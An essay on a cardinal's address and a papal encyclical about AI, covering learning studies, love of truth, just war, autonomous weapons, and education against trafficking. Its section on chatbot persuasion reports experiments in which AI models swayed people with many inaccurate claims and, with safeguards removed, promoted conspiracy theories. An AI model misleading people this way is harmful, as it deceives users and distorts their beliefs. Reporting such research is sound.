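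Reviews that pool many trials are mostly favourable. *The calculator analogy*, a paper on the virtues people need for using AI, cites four large meta-analyses from 2025 that found moderate to large benefits for achievement and knowledge. In one of them, benefits for students' autonomy and agency were smaller and more fragile. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* (2026) pooled 12 trials of personalised AI learning aids, with 955 participants, and found an average knowledge gain of 0.53 standard deviations. But the results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a loss of 0.81 to a gain of 1.88, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence very low.

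Fan's review gives two reasons to discount such averages. Many studies measure work that students do while they can still use AI, so the results reflect how good the AI is more than what the students have learned. Many studies are also too small. One review of 56 studies found that only 21 per cent met a minimum standard for sample size.

### What separates the two groups of trials

The results depend more on which part of the thinking people hand over to AI than on whether they use it. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the four programmers who had the AI write all their code averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Four others, who kept asking it to fix or check their work, averaged 24 per cent and were the slowest. The seven who asked only conceptual questions and corrected their own errors averaged 65 per cent, about the same as people without AI. The two who let the AI write the code and then questioned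 it until they understood the result averaged 86 per cent. The groups are too small for the exact numbers to mean much, but the pattern suggests that even a complete answer does no harm if the learner studies it.

Contractor and Reyes found a similar difference. Participants who asked for explanations gained the most, while those who had the assistant generate text lost their gains when they could no longer use it. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of problems on their own, compared with 76 per cent for those who asked for hints.

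These comparisons have a serious weakness, because people chose how to use the AI. The 37 people in Liu and colleagues' experiment who said they had ignored the assistant solved 89 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for the control group. The assistant can't have taught them anything if they didn't use it, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start. The same could be true of people who ask for hints. Pretest scores didn't differ significantly, but the pretest had only three easy fraction problems, which can't show much about ability or motivation.

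Bastani and colleagues' trial is stronger on this point because pupils didn't choose between the chatbot and the tutor. Fan concludes that an AI system's design affects learning, but that the obvious explanation, that learning depends on who does the thinking, is still unproven. That seems right, though psychologists had good reason to expect this explanation to hold before chatbots existed. Robert and Elizabeth Bjork call the effort of remembering, checking and correcting a "desirable difficulty" because practice that feels harder often produces longer-lasting knowledge.

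A teacher could therefore read paragraph 140 as advice to keep AI away from whatever the lesson is meant to teach. A history student can reasonably have AI format her footnotes, but not build her argument. Once she has written it, she can ask the AI to criticize it.

### Teaching people to know their limits

Rozenblit and Keil's work offers a simple exercise in humility. A student who closes the summary and explains the subject in her own words will usually find out what she doesn't know. Philip Fernbach and colleagues tried this with political policies in 2013. People who had to explain how a policy would work lowered their estimates of their own understanding, and their opinions became more moderate. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiments in 2021, participants again lowered their estimates, but their opinions stayed as extreme as before. The exercise makes people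 more realistic about how well they understand a particular topic, but it doesn't necessarily change how they think.

Longer training has had some success. Igor Grossmann and colleagues reported in *Training for Wisdom* (2021) that people who kept a diary in the third person for a month reasoned more wisely about conflicts than people who kept one in the first person. Their measure of wisdom included intellectual humility. Tenelle Porter and colleagues found in 2020 that students with more intellectual humility put more effort into learning when it got difficult, and that briefly increasing people's humility in an experiment also increased that effort.

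None of this shows that a school can make pupils humble for life, or that humble pupils use AI better. Telling pupils to reflect may not be enough. In a semester-long trial with 329 students that Fan describes, the odds that students revised their work were about three times higher when AI feedback told them what to change than when it only prompted them to reflect. Beginners often didn't know what to do with the reflective questions. Czerny's appeal to patience and effort could fail in the same way unless teachers also show students what to do when they get stuck.

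### What more accurate summaries change

Czerny's aside that summaries may contain errors is becoming outdated faster than the rest of his argument. AI summaries have become much more accurate, and on many subjects a student is now less likely to find a mistake in one than in her own notes. Teachers who point to errors to persuade pupils to read the original will find pupils harder to convince every year. The remaining errors may also do more damage, because people stop checking a source that is nearly always right.

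His point about nuance has held up better. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), compared 4,900 AI summaries with the scientific texts they summarised. The models often turned a cautious finding about the people in a study into a general claim, and newer models did so more than older ones. The models tested are now well out of date, and today's may overgeneralise less. But any summary leaves something out, and a reader who sees only the summary can't tell what is missing.

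Better models don't remove the need for effort. Most people who read a perfect summary of how a zip works would still be unable to explain one the next morning. In Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments, the assistant had the correct solutions, and people still did worse afterwards. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between students who used older and newer versions of ChatGPT.

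Czerny's claim that learning needs other people is harder to defend, at least for physics. The Harvard students learned more alone with an AI tutor than in class with other students. A well-designed tutor can also object, ask questions and wait for an answer, which is part of what Plato meant by striking ideas together. But Leo writes in paragraph 147 that schools should also offer time for "developing trustworthy relationships", and Kestin and colleagues' physics tests didn't measure those.

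## Love for truth and the desire for peace

Czerny's second theme, love for truth, gives students a reason to learn, which humility alone doesn't. He said at the Lateran that people were created to know the truth and love the good, and that civilisation rests on this desire, which "is not an algorithm". El Catolicismo reports that he called this ability to know and love the students' greatest dignity and urged them to let nothing and nobody deprive them of the right to it. That appeal is the part of the reported address closest to the title's "new forms of slavery", because it names something others could take from a person, though he doesn't seem to have said who might take it.

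His remark that people with power or influence don't own the truth repeats paragraph 137 of the encyclical almost word for word. In the paragraphs before it, Leo XIV writes that AI amplifies disinformation (132) and that the owners of powerful technology can influence what huge numbers of people believe about the world and even about God (133). He also writes that democracy weakens when citizens settle for what seems useful and stop asking what is true (134). He hopes young people will learn "to seek and love the truth" at school (143), and he fears an education system in which a constant flow of information replaces research and reflection (146).

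### What loving the truth involves

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, thought that even the desire to know needs discipline. In the *Summa Theologiae* he calls the well-ordered desire studiousness and the disordered one curiosity, which he considers a vice. He holds that knowing the truth is good in itself, but that people can seek it wrongly by studying to feel superior, neglecting what they ought to be learning for something less useful, or attempting questions beyond their ability and falling into error. He cites Augustine, who admitted that a dog chasing a hare across a field could distract him from serious thought. A student who watches war footage until two in the morning with an essay due is distracted in much the same way.

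Studiousness also works against laziness. Aquinas observes that the mind wants knowledge but the body wants to avoid the trouble of getting it, so the virtue has to restrain the mind's desire and overcome the body's reluctance. Leo's complaint in paragraph 139 about apathy towards "the effort required for seeking the truth" is about this reluctance.

In *The Inquiring Mind* (2011), the American philosopher Jason Baehr argues that traits such as open-mindedness and intellectual courage are virtues because they involve a positive orientation towards truth, knowledge and understanding. Someone who checks her sources only to avoid being sacked has a useful habit but lacks the virtue. Baehr also counts curiosity as a virtue, but he means wondering why things are as they are, so he and Aquinas disagree less than the word suggests. They differ more over an atheist physicist who studies stars for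 their own sake. Baehr would admire her without reservation, whereas Aquinas thought knowledge of created things should ultimately lead to God. Czerny is closer to Aquinas because he links knowing the truth to loving the good.

Loving the truth is easy to confuse with wanting to be right. Suppose a man has told his friends that crime in his city is rising, then sees figures showing that it has fallen for five years. He may wince, but if he loves the truth he'll be glad to know, whereas if he wants to be right he'll look for other figures. Loving the truth is also different from collecting information. Someone who reads 200 headlines a day about a war may understand it less well than someone who has read one good history of the region, and Leo makes a similar point about people who "know many things" but can't connect them (146).

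### Dante's Ulysses

The news report pairs Czerny's words with a line from Dante's *Divine Comedy*, which says that people were not made to live like beasts but to follow virtue and knowledge. The line is an awkward choice because its speaker is in hell. It is not entirely clear from the report whether Czerny quoted the line or the reporter added it.

The speaker is Ulysses, the Greek hero of the Trojan War. He speaks from inside a flame in the eighth circle of hell, where Dante puts people who used their intelligence to deceive. Ulysses says that neither his son, his father nor his wife could hold back his desire to see the world. He sailed with a small crew, who were old and slow by the time they reached the Pillars of Hercules, the limit beyond which nobody was supposed to sail. There he gave a short speech that included the line about virtue and knowledge, and it made the men so eager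 to go on that he could hardly have stopped them. Five months later they sighted a mountain, a whirlwind struck the ship, and they all drowned.

Critics have argued for centuries about whether Dante condemns the voyage. The offences the poem lists are Ulysses' tricks in the war, such as the wooden horse. Dante also opened his *Convivio* with Aristotle's remark that everyone naturally desires to know, so he probably believed the line, even though he gave it to Ulysses, who used it to lead his crew to their deaths.

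This makes Ulysses a poor authority for Czerny's second theme but a good example of his third, the use of knowledge to manipulate people. Ulysses appeals to his men's best desire but tells them nothing about what lies ahead. A company that advertises a chatbot with talk of discovery can do the same, and so can a university or a church. A listener who loves the truth has to ask for the facts even when the speaker is praising her love of truth.

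Primo Levi recalled the line at Auschwitz, where the SS hired out prisoners like him to a chemical company as slave labor. In *If This Is a Man* (1947), he describes trying to recite the canto to a fellow prisoner on the way to fetch soup. When he reached these words, he forgot for a moment who and where he was. The moment did not free him, but it is close to what Czerny seems to mean by a dignity nobody should be able to take away.

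### Truth as a common good

Suppose a town has to decide whether to replace its water pipes. The residents can't choose sensibly without knowing how much lead is in the water, and hardly any of them could measure it. They depend on a laboratory to test it, an official to publish the result, and a reporter to ask whether the test was reliable. Any resident can use the result without leaving less of it for the others. But if the water company could hide it, it would have power over everyone who drinks the water.

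Leo writes in paragraph 132 that establishing facts takes verification, argument and trust between people, and that it can't come from "centralized or automated control". The objection applies to a government ministry that rules on what is true as much as to a platform that does so. He asks instead for serious journalism, places for debate, and rules that make it clearer how platforms select what people see (137).

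The sentence Czerny repeated makes more sense as a demand that people who control the channels of information shouldn't be free to decide what everyone else can find out. Taken literally, it is trivial, because nobody, powerful or not, can own the fact that there is lead in the water. But the powerful can own the test results and decide how many people see them.

The Catholic Church is an odd body to make that demand, because it has long claimed to hold the truth that matters most, and in 1633 its Inquisition sentenced Galileo for teaching that the Earth moves. Leo criticises the use of power to impose on others what they should accept as true, yet in the same paragraph (133) he speaks of universally valid truths that conscience "must accept". A sceptic will ask who decides which truths those are.

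As part of his answer, Leo admits in paragraph 138 that Christian communities haven't always been honest about facts, and he recalls with shame the painful truths that have emerged about members of the Church. He thanks the journalists who exposed abuses and says the Church mustn't wait for others to force it to face them. In paragraph 25, he denies that the Church has a monopoly on truth and calls truth a gift to share.

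Some Catholics think he concedes too much there. Stefano Fontana argues in New Daily Compass' *Magnifica humanitas mille letture e un problema di linguaggio* that the wording is ambiguous, and that it seems wrong if it means the Church can't defend and teach the truth. The Italian text he quotes describes truth as something not to be "claimed", while the Vatican's English version uses "monopolized". His objection is fair against the Italian but weak against the English, because a teacher can defend a view without claiming that nobody else has any truth.

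Leo's confession works well for facts, which reporters and courts can check from outside, but less well for doctrine, where the Church is its own judge. Leo gives a better answer in paragraph 34, where he recalls the Second Vatican Council's teaching that nobody should force people to act against their conscience or stop them from seeking the truth. On Pettit's account of domination, a church that can't make adults believe or stay doesn't dominate them, however certain it is. But children can't leave so easily, and paragraph 143 gives parents an "inalienable right" to choose schooling that fits their convictions. A 15-year-old whose school hides the arguments against his parents' religion could reasonably quote Czerny to his parents.

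### Chatbots that change people's minds

Leo's worry that technology lets its owners shape beliefs is now fairly easy to test. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults, in which 19 AI models tried to persuade people on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 among those who initially disagreed. When the researchers checked some participants a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

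Tailoring arguments to someone's personal details made them less than a point more persuasive on average, a much smaller effect than many people fear. Models were most persuasive when their instructions or training led them to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, but the more they did so, the less accurate they became. Instructing one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information reduced its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 per cent. The most persuasive set-up made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which about 30 per cent were inaccurate. A participant therefore received six or seven wrong claims in a chat that typically lasted about nine minutes, with little chance to check them.

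Chatbots also seem to influence voters' choice of candidate. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots before national elections in three countries. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by around 10 points. Chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

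These are large effects, but the participants had agreed to talk politics with a chatbot. A real campaign would first have to get people to do that, and its opponents would have chatbots too. Companies have also replaced the models in these experiments with much stronger ones. Stronger models have more facts available and invent fewer, so the exact trade-off between persuasion and accuracy may have changed.

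Chatbots can also talk people out of false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it (*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, 2024). GPT-4 Turbo then responded to each person's evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found 127 true and one misleading.

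Costello and others later tested the reverse in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). In conversations with 2,724 Americans, GPT-4o was instructed to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory the participant was unsure about. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and participants preferred the version that promoted the conspiracy. The standard model raised belief almost as much. But a corrective conversation afterward reversed the increase, and instructing the model to use only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting the conspiracy.

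In both directions, people changed their minds because someone offered them evidence. A person who loves the truth ought to do this, but it makes her easier to mislead when false evidence arrives faster than she can check it. Czerny's advice to students therefore protects them only if they also verify what they hear. The experiments support paragraph 137 more strongly, because the result depended heavily on instructions that the person in the conversation couldn't see.

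### Knowledge as power

Czerny began his third theme by recalling that Francis Bacon, the English philosopher and statesman, said in the sixteenth century that knowledge is power. He said that knowledge has now become an instrument of manipulation, and that people distort the truth for personal gain or use it as a weapon against a supposed enemy.

Bacon's original sentence is about God and comes from a short Latin essay on heresies in his *Meditationes Sacrae* (1597), where he criticises theologians who claim that God foresees more than God controls. He argues that this makes no sense because God's knowledge is itself a power. He came nearer to the modern slogan in the *Novum Organum* (1620), where he wrote that human knowledge and human power meet, since people can't produce an effect without knowing its cause. He had in mind effects such as curing diseases.

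Bacon would probably have agreed with Czerny about the misuse. In *The Advancement of Learning* (1605) he lists bad reasons for seeking knowledge, including to have "a fort or commanding ground, for strife and contention" and to build a tower for a proud mind to stand on, an image close to Leo's use of Babel. Bacon thought the right purpose was to honour God and relieve human suffering.

Czerny was especially worried about "ideological wars", which simplify reality for propaganda. The news report gives no examples, but Leo writes in paragraph 192 that algorithms rewarding conflict, friend-or-foe thinking and disinformation prepare people to accept war. The evidence for this is mixed. The experiment that reordered feeds on X had only a small effect, and propagandists in 1914 succeeded with newspapers and posters. Longer conversations with a persuasive chatbot may matter more than feeds.

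Czerny's remedy is a desire for peace that includes both the absence of fighting and what he said Leo calls the disarmament "of heart, mind and life". John XXIII had already argued in *Pacem in Terris* (1963), written after the Cuban missile crisis, that disarmament would fail unless it reached people's souls. Leo begins with language, asking everyone to examine the prejudice and aggression in their own words (214). At the encyclical's launch, he said that AI itself must be disarmed, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed* (2026). In September, he called for AI systems that help peace efforts and don't deepen divisions, according to Mediapool's *Папата* (2026).

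The desire for peace can conflict with the love for truth. A bishop who kept quiet about an abusive priest may have told himself that he was sparing his diocese a bitter fight. Leo seems to see this danger, since he rejects "an absence of conflict at any cost" (215) and counts denouncing injustice among the good uses of words (214). When the two conflict, he favours telling the truth, but without contempt for the person hearing it.

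### Czerny in Sofia

On 17 November, six days before the Lateran address, Czerny presented the encyclical in Sofia at an event that the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences organised with the Vatican's embassy. According to InfoVaticana's *Czerny, al presentar «Magnifica humanitas» en Bulgaria* (2026), he said that the pope considers the theory of "just war" outdated. He added that people often use the phrase loosely to excuse aggression, at a time when weapons are more destructive than ever.

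Just war theory, a tradition going back to Augustine and Aquinas, sets moral conditions for fighting. In the Catholic Church's current catechism, the aggressor must be doing lasting, grave and certain damage, other means must have failed, force must have a serious chance of success, and it must not cause worse evils than it removes. Leo calls the theory outdated in paragraph 192 but keeps the right to self-defence "in the strictest sense". The subject was politically sensitive because the Trump administration had recently invoked the theory and the pope had clashed with the administration over the war in Iran, according to the AFP report in Gulf Today's *No AI algorithm can make war morally acceptable, says Pope Leo* (2026).

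Senior churchmen disagree about how much has changed. Cardinal Fernández, the Vatican's head of doctrine, called the move away from just war theory the encyclical's most important novelty (Wiara.pl, *Kard. Fernández krytykuje pojęcie wojny sprawiedliwej*, 2026). Cardinal McElroy, the archbishop of Washington, also welcomes the shift towards peace-building and nonviolence (*With Pope Leo leading, peace teaching is eclipsing just war tradition*). But about a week before Czerny spoke in Sofia, Paul Gallagher, who runs the Vatican's relations with states, defended the doctrine against what he called "dangerous pacifism". InfoVaticana adds that the sentence "there is no just war", which some headlines attributed to Leo, isn't in the encyclical, and that Czerny himself prefers to speak of "just defence".

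The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Leo still requires that force be a last resort (197), that it be proportionate (203) and that soldiers spare civilians (199), all conditions from the just war tradition. Both views allow an invaded country to fight back. They could differ over whether a government may send troops to stop a massacre in a neighbouring country. Just war theory might allow that, but self-defence in the strictest sense would not, unless it includes defending other people. Leo writes that neutrality is sometimes unjust (216) but does not say whether force may then be used.

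Much of the Sofia talk was about AI in war, which had troubled Leo since at least the spring. At the launch in May he said that "very troubling voices" had reached him about increasingly autonomous weapons (Holy See Press Office), and in October he repeated that the use of force must stay under effective human control (News.bg's *Папата призова да не се делегират решения, свързани с оръжия* (2026)). Czerny set out the encyclical's three criteria. It must be possible to identify everyone responsible, from the people who design and train a system to those who use it. Whoever decides on lethal force must have time to judge. The system must also distinguish civilians from fighters and spare what civilians need to survive.

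The criterion about time is the most demanding, because an army can nominally satisfy the other two by having an officer approve each strike. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, citing intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. It said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising an attack, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said analysts checked each target independently. If the magazine's account is right, the army failed to meet Leo's second criterion even though a human made every decision.

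Generals will object that an army that pauses to think will lose to one that doesn't. They are plainly right about shooting down an incoming missile, and Leo's rule doesn't forbid that, because nobody is inside the missile. The objection is weaker for attacks on people, since a suspected militant at home with his family will usually still be there in an hour. It is stronger for a battle between fast-moving forces, which is presumably why Leo also wants shared international limits (200), so that no army gains by removing the pause.

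Czerny ended his remarks in Sofia by saying that the roots of both war and peace lie within each person, and that everyone must calm the aggression in their own heart. This is sound advice for someone about to post an insult, but personal aggression explains only part of why wars happen. Leo points to arms manufacturers' profits (193) and to leaders who may start a conflict to distract from trouble at home (208). Even a calm officer with 20 seconds to approve a strike needs more time and the right to refuse.

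## Whether education can free people from these forms of slavery

Czerny's title refers to breaking chains, but as far as the reports show, he never explained how humility, love for truth and a desire for peace would do this. *Magnifica Humanitas* partly explains it. In paragraph 180, Leo XIV writes that the search for truth, education, work and the new forms of slavery are "not isolated phenomena", because in all of them technology can reduce a person to "data, a cog in a machine or a commodity". If all these harms come from the same way of regarding people, schools might weaken them all by teaching people to regard each other differently.

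### The argument, reconstructed

The argument below is a reconstruction. Neither Czerny, as reported, nor Leo sets it out like this.

1. These harms persist partly because people don't see them or can't judge what others tell them.
2. Formation, the Catholic term for education that shapes character as well as knowledge, improves people's sight and judgement.
3. People formed in this way act differently as users, workers, designers, investors and voters.
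4. Enough of them act, in places where it matters, to reduce the harms.
5. So formation helps to break the chains.

People easily leave out the fourth step because they like to assume that good actions work. Leo comes close to the second and third steps. In paragraph 147 he wants schools to teach moderation and respect for other people's rights, and in paragraph 181 he asks citizens to cultivate "responsibility, moderation, discernment and a sense of truth".

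Many Christians will also think of Jesus's saying in John's Gospel that the truth will make people free (8:32). When his listeners object that they have never been anyone's slaves, he answers that everyone who sins is a slave to sin. "Truth" here means Jesus's own teaching, not facts about supply chains, and the slavery is inside the person, so the saying applies better to people who use technology compulsively than to people held captive.

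"Breaking the chains" could mean that education frees the student from her own dependence on feeds and chatbots, or that it moves her to free someone else. Freeing herself takes good judgement and some self-control, but to free a captive in Myanmar she also has to influence people she'll never meet.

### Whether people fail to see the harm

For data work, the claim that people don't see the harm is largely true. Hiruy Gebreegziabher, who studies modern slavery at the University of Notre Dame Australia, told McKeown that this work is harder to track than mining because it is remote and scattered. McKeown asked six companies what they were doing about exploitation in their AI supply chains. Microsoft declined to comment, and Meta, Google, OpenAI, Scale AI and Anthropic didn't reply. Even a student with excellent judgement can't examine a list of contractors that nobody has published. Leo calls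 the chain of exploitation "deliberately hidden" (173), and a disclosure law would expose it faster than an ethics course would.

The claim is less convincing for trafficking. *An Issue of “Otherness”* (Boittin, Evans and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey of 5,000 people in ten districts of Nepal. About 93 per cent called trafficking a very big or extremely big problem for the country, but 73 per cent said it was not a big problem at all in their own ward, the smallest unit of local government. Some of them may have been right, but in nearly 59 per cent of the 160 wards, at least one resident thought a friend or relative had been trafficked. Most people knew about trafficking but didn't believe it applied to them. More than half of the migrants who had heard stories of deceived workers before leaving home thought the same thing couldn't happen to them.

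### What teaching changed in Nepal

Archer, Boittin and Mo (2016), in *Reducing Vulnerability to Human Trafficking*, tested whether awareness campaigns could change this. They randomly assigned people to receive a factual poster, true-to-life stories or nothing. The stories came as a graphic novel, a radio drama or a film-like version with sound. Some focused on danger, while others showed characters taking charge of their decisions. The researchers questioned participants immediately afterwards and again about six months later.

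About 10% of people who had seen a campaign recognised trafficking among their family and friends, compared with 4% of those who hadn't, according to USAID, the American aid agency that helped pay for the study. General knowledge of trafficking was still higher at the second survey, but the sense of urgency had mostly faded. The campaigns didn't make people more likely to think trafficking was a problem in their own community, even when the researchers told them the stories came from their village.

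After the campaigns, participants blamed victims of sex trafficking less but victims of labour trafficking more. The second change was arguably for the worse, and it possibly happened because a story about warning signs suggests that the victim should have noticed them. It matters here because most captives in scam compounds are victims of labour trafficking.

Czerny could fairly reply that formation, which he describes as a long road, takes more than a poster. Two experiments in the Indian state of Bihar support him. In *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (2021), Sumitra Badrinathan gave adults an hour-long lesson in spotting false stories and found no overall improvement. She and three colleagues later tested a four-month school course with about 13,500 pupils in 583 villages (*Countering Misinformation Early*, 2025). The pupils and their parents became better at telling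 true claims from false ones, and the pupils were still better at it four months after the course ended.

Short lessons about AI can also make pupils more suspicious of its advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru (2025) gave some secondary school pupils a text explaining how ChatGPT works and where it fails, then had everyone solve maths puzzles with its suggestions, half of which were wrong. Pupils followed the wrong suggestions about 52 per cent of the time. The text didn't significantly reduce that, and those who had read it ignored more of the correct suggestions.

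Teaching people what AI is made of might still change how much they want it. Stephanie Tully and colleagues found in 2025 that people who know less about AI are more inclined to use it, partly because it seems magical to them. Leo insists that nothing in AI is "immaterial or magical" (173), and teaching this could therefore make people somewhat less enthusiastic. But using AI less doesn't by itself help a labeller, who might lose her job.

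### From knowing to acting

The Nepal researchers also measured one political act, posting an anti-trafficking card to the government. Exposure to a campaign raised the share of people who did this from 5.9 to 10.2 per cent, or about one extra card for every 23 people reached, according to IIE's *An Experimental Intervention Using Anti-Trafficking Campaigns*. People's behaviour did change, but posting a card takes little effort, and the figures don't show what the government did with the cards.

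The campaigns had less effect on people as voters. Archer and colleagues found that opinions on most anti-trafficking policies did not change, though more than 80 per cent of people already supported measures such as stricter punishment and less corruption, which left little room for a rise. Support did rise for better coordination and for giving people more information about trafficking. In the long run, the campaigns also made people less likely to say that lack of information was the main reason for trafficking. At the start, people had named unemployment most often.

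People in danger often can't act on what they learn. *Evidence for Impact* (2025), a review by the research charity Innovations for Poverty Action of studies funded by the US State Department, describes a randomised trial with 3,000 refugees and asylum seekers in Greece. Some got legal information from a website and others personal help over WhatsApp. Both groups came to understand exploitation better, especially those who got personal help, but their behaviour changed little because they still had nowhere safe to live and no legal way to stay. In Nigeria, accounts from returned migrants, along with advice on local jobs, made people more aware of the dangers of the land route to the Mediterranean, but only those who believed they could earn a living at home changed their behaviour.

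These trials don't rule out that awareness sometimes prevents trafficking. *Human Trafficking Prevention*, an earlier review of 19 evaluations by Innovations for Poverty Action, drew heavily on research about unsafe migration because few studies dealt with trafficking itself. A newer trial in Ethiopia comes closer to what Czerny has in mind. It gives women who have registered for work abroad information and guided reflection on what they expect from migrating. Its registry entry, *Information, Expectations, and Migration Decisions*, lists the trial as ongoing.

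### Buyers and designers

Some shoppers will pay more for products labelled as treating workers better. Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira tested this in an American grocery chain (*Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, 2015). Sales of two popular coffees were almost 10 per cent higher when they carried a Fair Trade label than when they carried a meaningless one. When the shops raised prices, sales of the more expensive coffee held steady after an 8 per cent increase, but sales of the cheaper one fell by 30 per cent after a 9 per cent increase. Fair Trade covers working conditions and prices in general, so the result doesn't directly measure what people would pay to avoid forced labour.

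Kristine Ehrich and Julie Irwin found in 2005 that shoppers who would use ethical information if they had it often didn't ask for it, especially if they cared about the issue, apparently because the answer might upset them. Lushombo's appeal to "care about knowing" is aimed at this habit, which a teacher could work on.

Chatbot users have no label to look for. The cost of paying data labellers more would hardly be an obstacle. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. If they alone paid enough to double the $3.8 billion data labelling market, each would pay about $5 a year. Users who would gladly pay that have no way to do so or to check that the money reached the labellers.

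Designers and managers have far more influence than users. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Nobody knows how much the employees' education contributed to this. A purchasing manager who rejects a content moderation bid because it depends on unpaid overtime probably helps workers more than thousands of scrupulous users could. Students who will hold such jobs are therefore a good place to start if formation is meant to free other people.

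### The captive and the student

The main objection to Czerny's approach is that force or poverty holds trafficked workers and child miners, not a lack of virtue. Humility would not have freed the Sri Lankan graduate locked in the scam compound, nor would it free a girl who crushes ore because her family needs the money. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Why Awareness Alone Cannot Prevent Human Trafficking* reports that people at risk in India often understood their situation precisely, but caste exclusion and missing documents kept them from acting on it. Czerny was speaking to students in Rome, not to the victims.

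When Frederick Douglass was a slave in Baltimore, his master stopped his lessons because he thought reading would make him unfit to be a slave. Douglass concluded that reading was the way to freedom. Yet in his *Narrative* (1845) he recalls that it sometimes felt like a curse, because it had given him "a view of my wretched condition, without the remedy". His education had strengthened his will to leave, but when he escaped by train in 1838, he also needed a free sailor's borrowed papers to get past the conductor.

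Teaching people in danger can also shift responsibility onto them. Innovations for Poverty Action points out that awareness campaigns leave much of the work of prevention to the people at risk. A school does something similar when it tells a 15-year-old to show moderation while a company's engineers keep adjusting his feed to hold his attention. Leo acknowledges this problem in paragraph 142, where he writes that parents can hardly resist such business models alone, and that laws should hold companies accountable "rather than shifting the whole burden of control onto families".

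But education has a better chance of helping the boy than the captive. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song found that people were partly unaware of their own problems with self-control, and that they used their phones substantially less when they could set limits in advance. A good teacher can help pupils notice these problems and show them how to use such limits. The argument for formation therefore works best where "slavery" is a metaphor. Where the slavery is literal, the student has to work through governments, companies and police, any of which can fail to act.

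People who learn about slavery far away sometimes act against it. In the early 1790s, hundreds of thousands of people in Britain signed petitions against the slave trade, and Thomas Clarkson, a leader of the campaign, estimated that about 300,000 had given up sugar grown by slaves. Most of them had probably never met anyone from a plantation and had learned about the trade from pamphlets, sermons and a famous diagram of a slave ship. Parliament did not abolish the trade until 1807, and the boycott alone would not have ended it. Meanwhile, enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose up in 1791 and won their freedom by fighting.

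### Reactions to the appeal to conscience

Leo can answer much of the objection, because he asks for laws and company action as well as education. Paragraph 181 divides responsibility among institutions, businesses, educators and citizens. Czerny's emphasis is a little different. He said in May that the encyclical invites people to look "beyond the mere level of technical control or institutional regulation", because the stakes are deeper. He has since called for stricter rules, so he evidently doesn't think virtue can replace them, although anyone who read only the reports of the Lateran address could miss that.

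Other Catholics at the May launch also stressed moral wisdom. *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ a call for moral wisdom in the age of AI* (Arocho Esteves, 2026) reports that Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, called the failure of moral wisdom to keep up with technical power perhaps the deepest challenge in the encyclical. But he also said that AI creates risks that exceed the capacity of "individual conscience, and even of institutions" to guide the technology. If so, better consciences are necessary but won't be enough. The British theologian Anna Rowlands asked the more political question of how people can resist the concentration of power in a few hands.

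Jordan Wales, a theologian in the Vatican's AI research group, told McKeown that Leo's passage on exploited workers serves as an examination of conscience. Gebreegziabher, who isn't asking anyone to avoid AI, called awareness a first step towards pressing for change, and neither of them suggests that awareness is enough.

Criticism of such appeals predates the encyclical. The American political scientist Michael Maniates argued in *Individualization* (2001) that when people treat environmental damage as a matter of personal choices, such as what to buy, they stop thinking about institutions and power. A student who gives up chatbots and thinks that solves the problem may make the same mistake.

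Catholics have had their own version of this dispute. In 1984 the Vatican's doctrinal office, led by Joseph Ratzinger, the future Benedict XVI, criticised forms of liberation theology, a Latin American movement that puts the struggle of the poor against oppression at the centre of Christian faith. The office argued that unjust structures are more a result of human action than a cause of it, so people must be converted first. The Uruguayan Jesuit Juan Luis Segundo replied with a book. Ratzinger's office was right that people build the structures, but a labeller in Nairobi needs protection now, and a wage law protects her even from executives who are never converted.

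Many people at risk already trust the Church, which gives it an advantage over most campaigners. Innovations for Poverty Action reports that the messenger's credibility often determined whether migrant domestic workers in Hong Kong listened at all. In Guatemala, warnings protected people only when they named the particular risks in that community. The Lateran trains priests from many countries, some of whom will serve in towns where recruiters operate. A sermon on the dangers of migration will probably change little there, but a priest who knows which agency is currently making false offers, and where to find honest work or a lawyer, could keep someone out of a compound.
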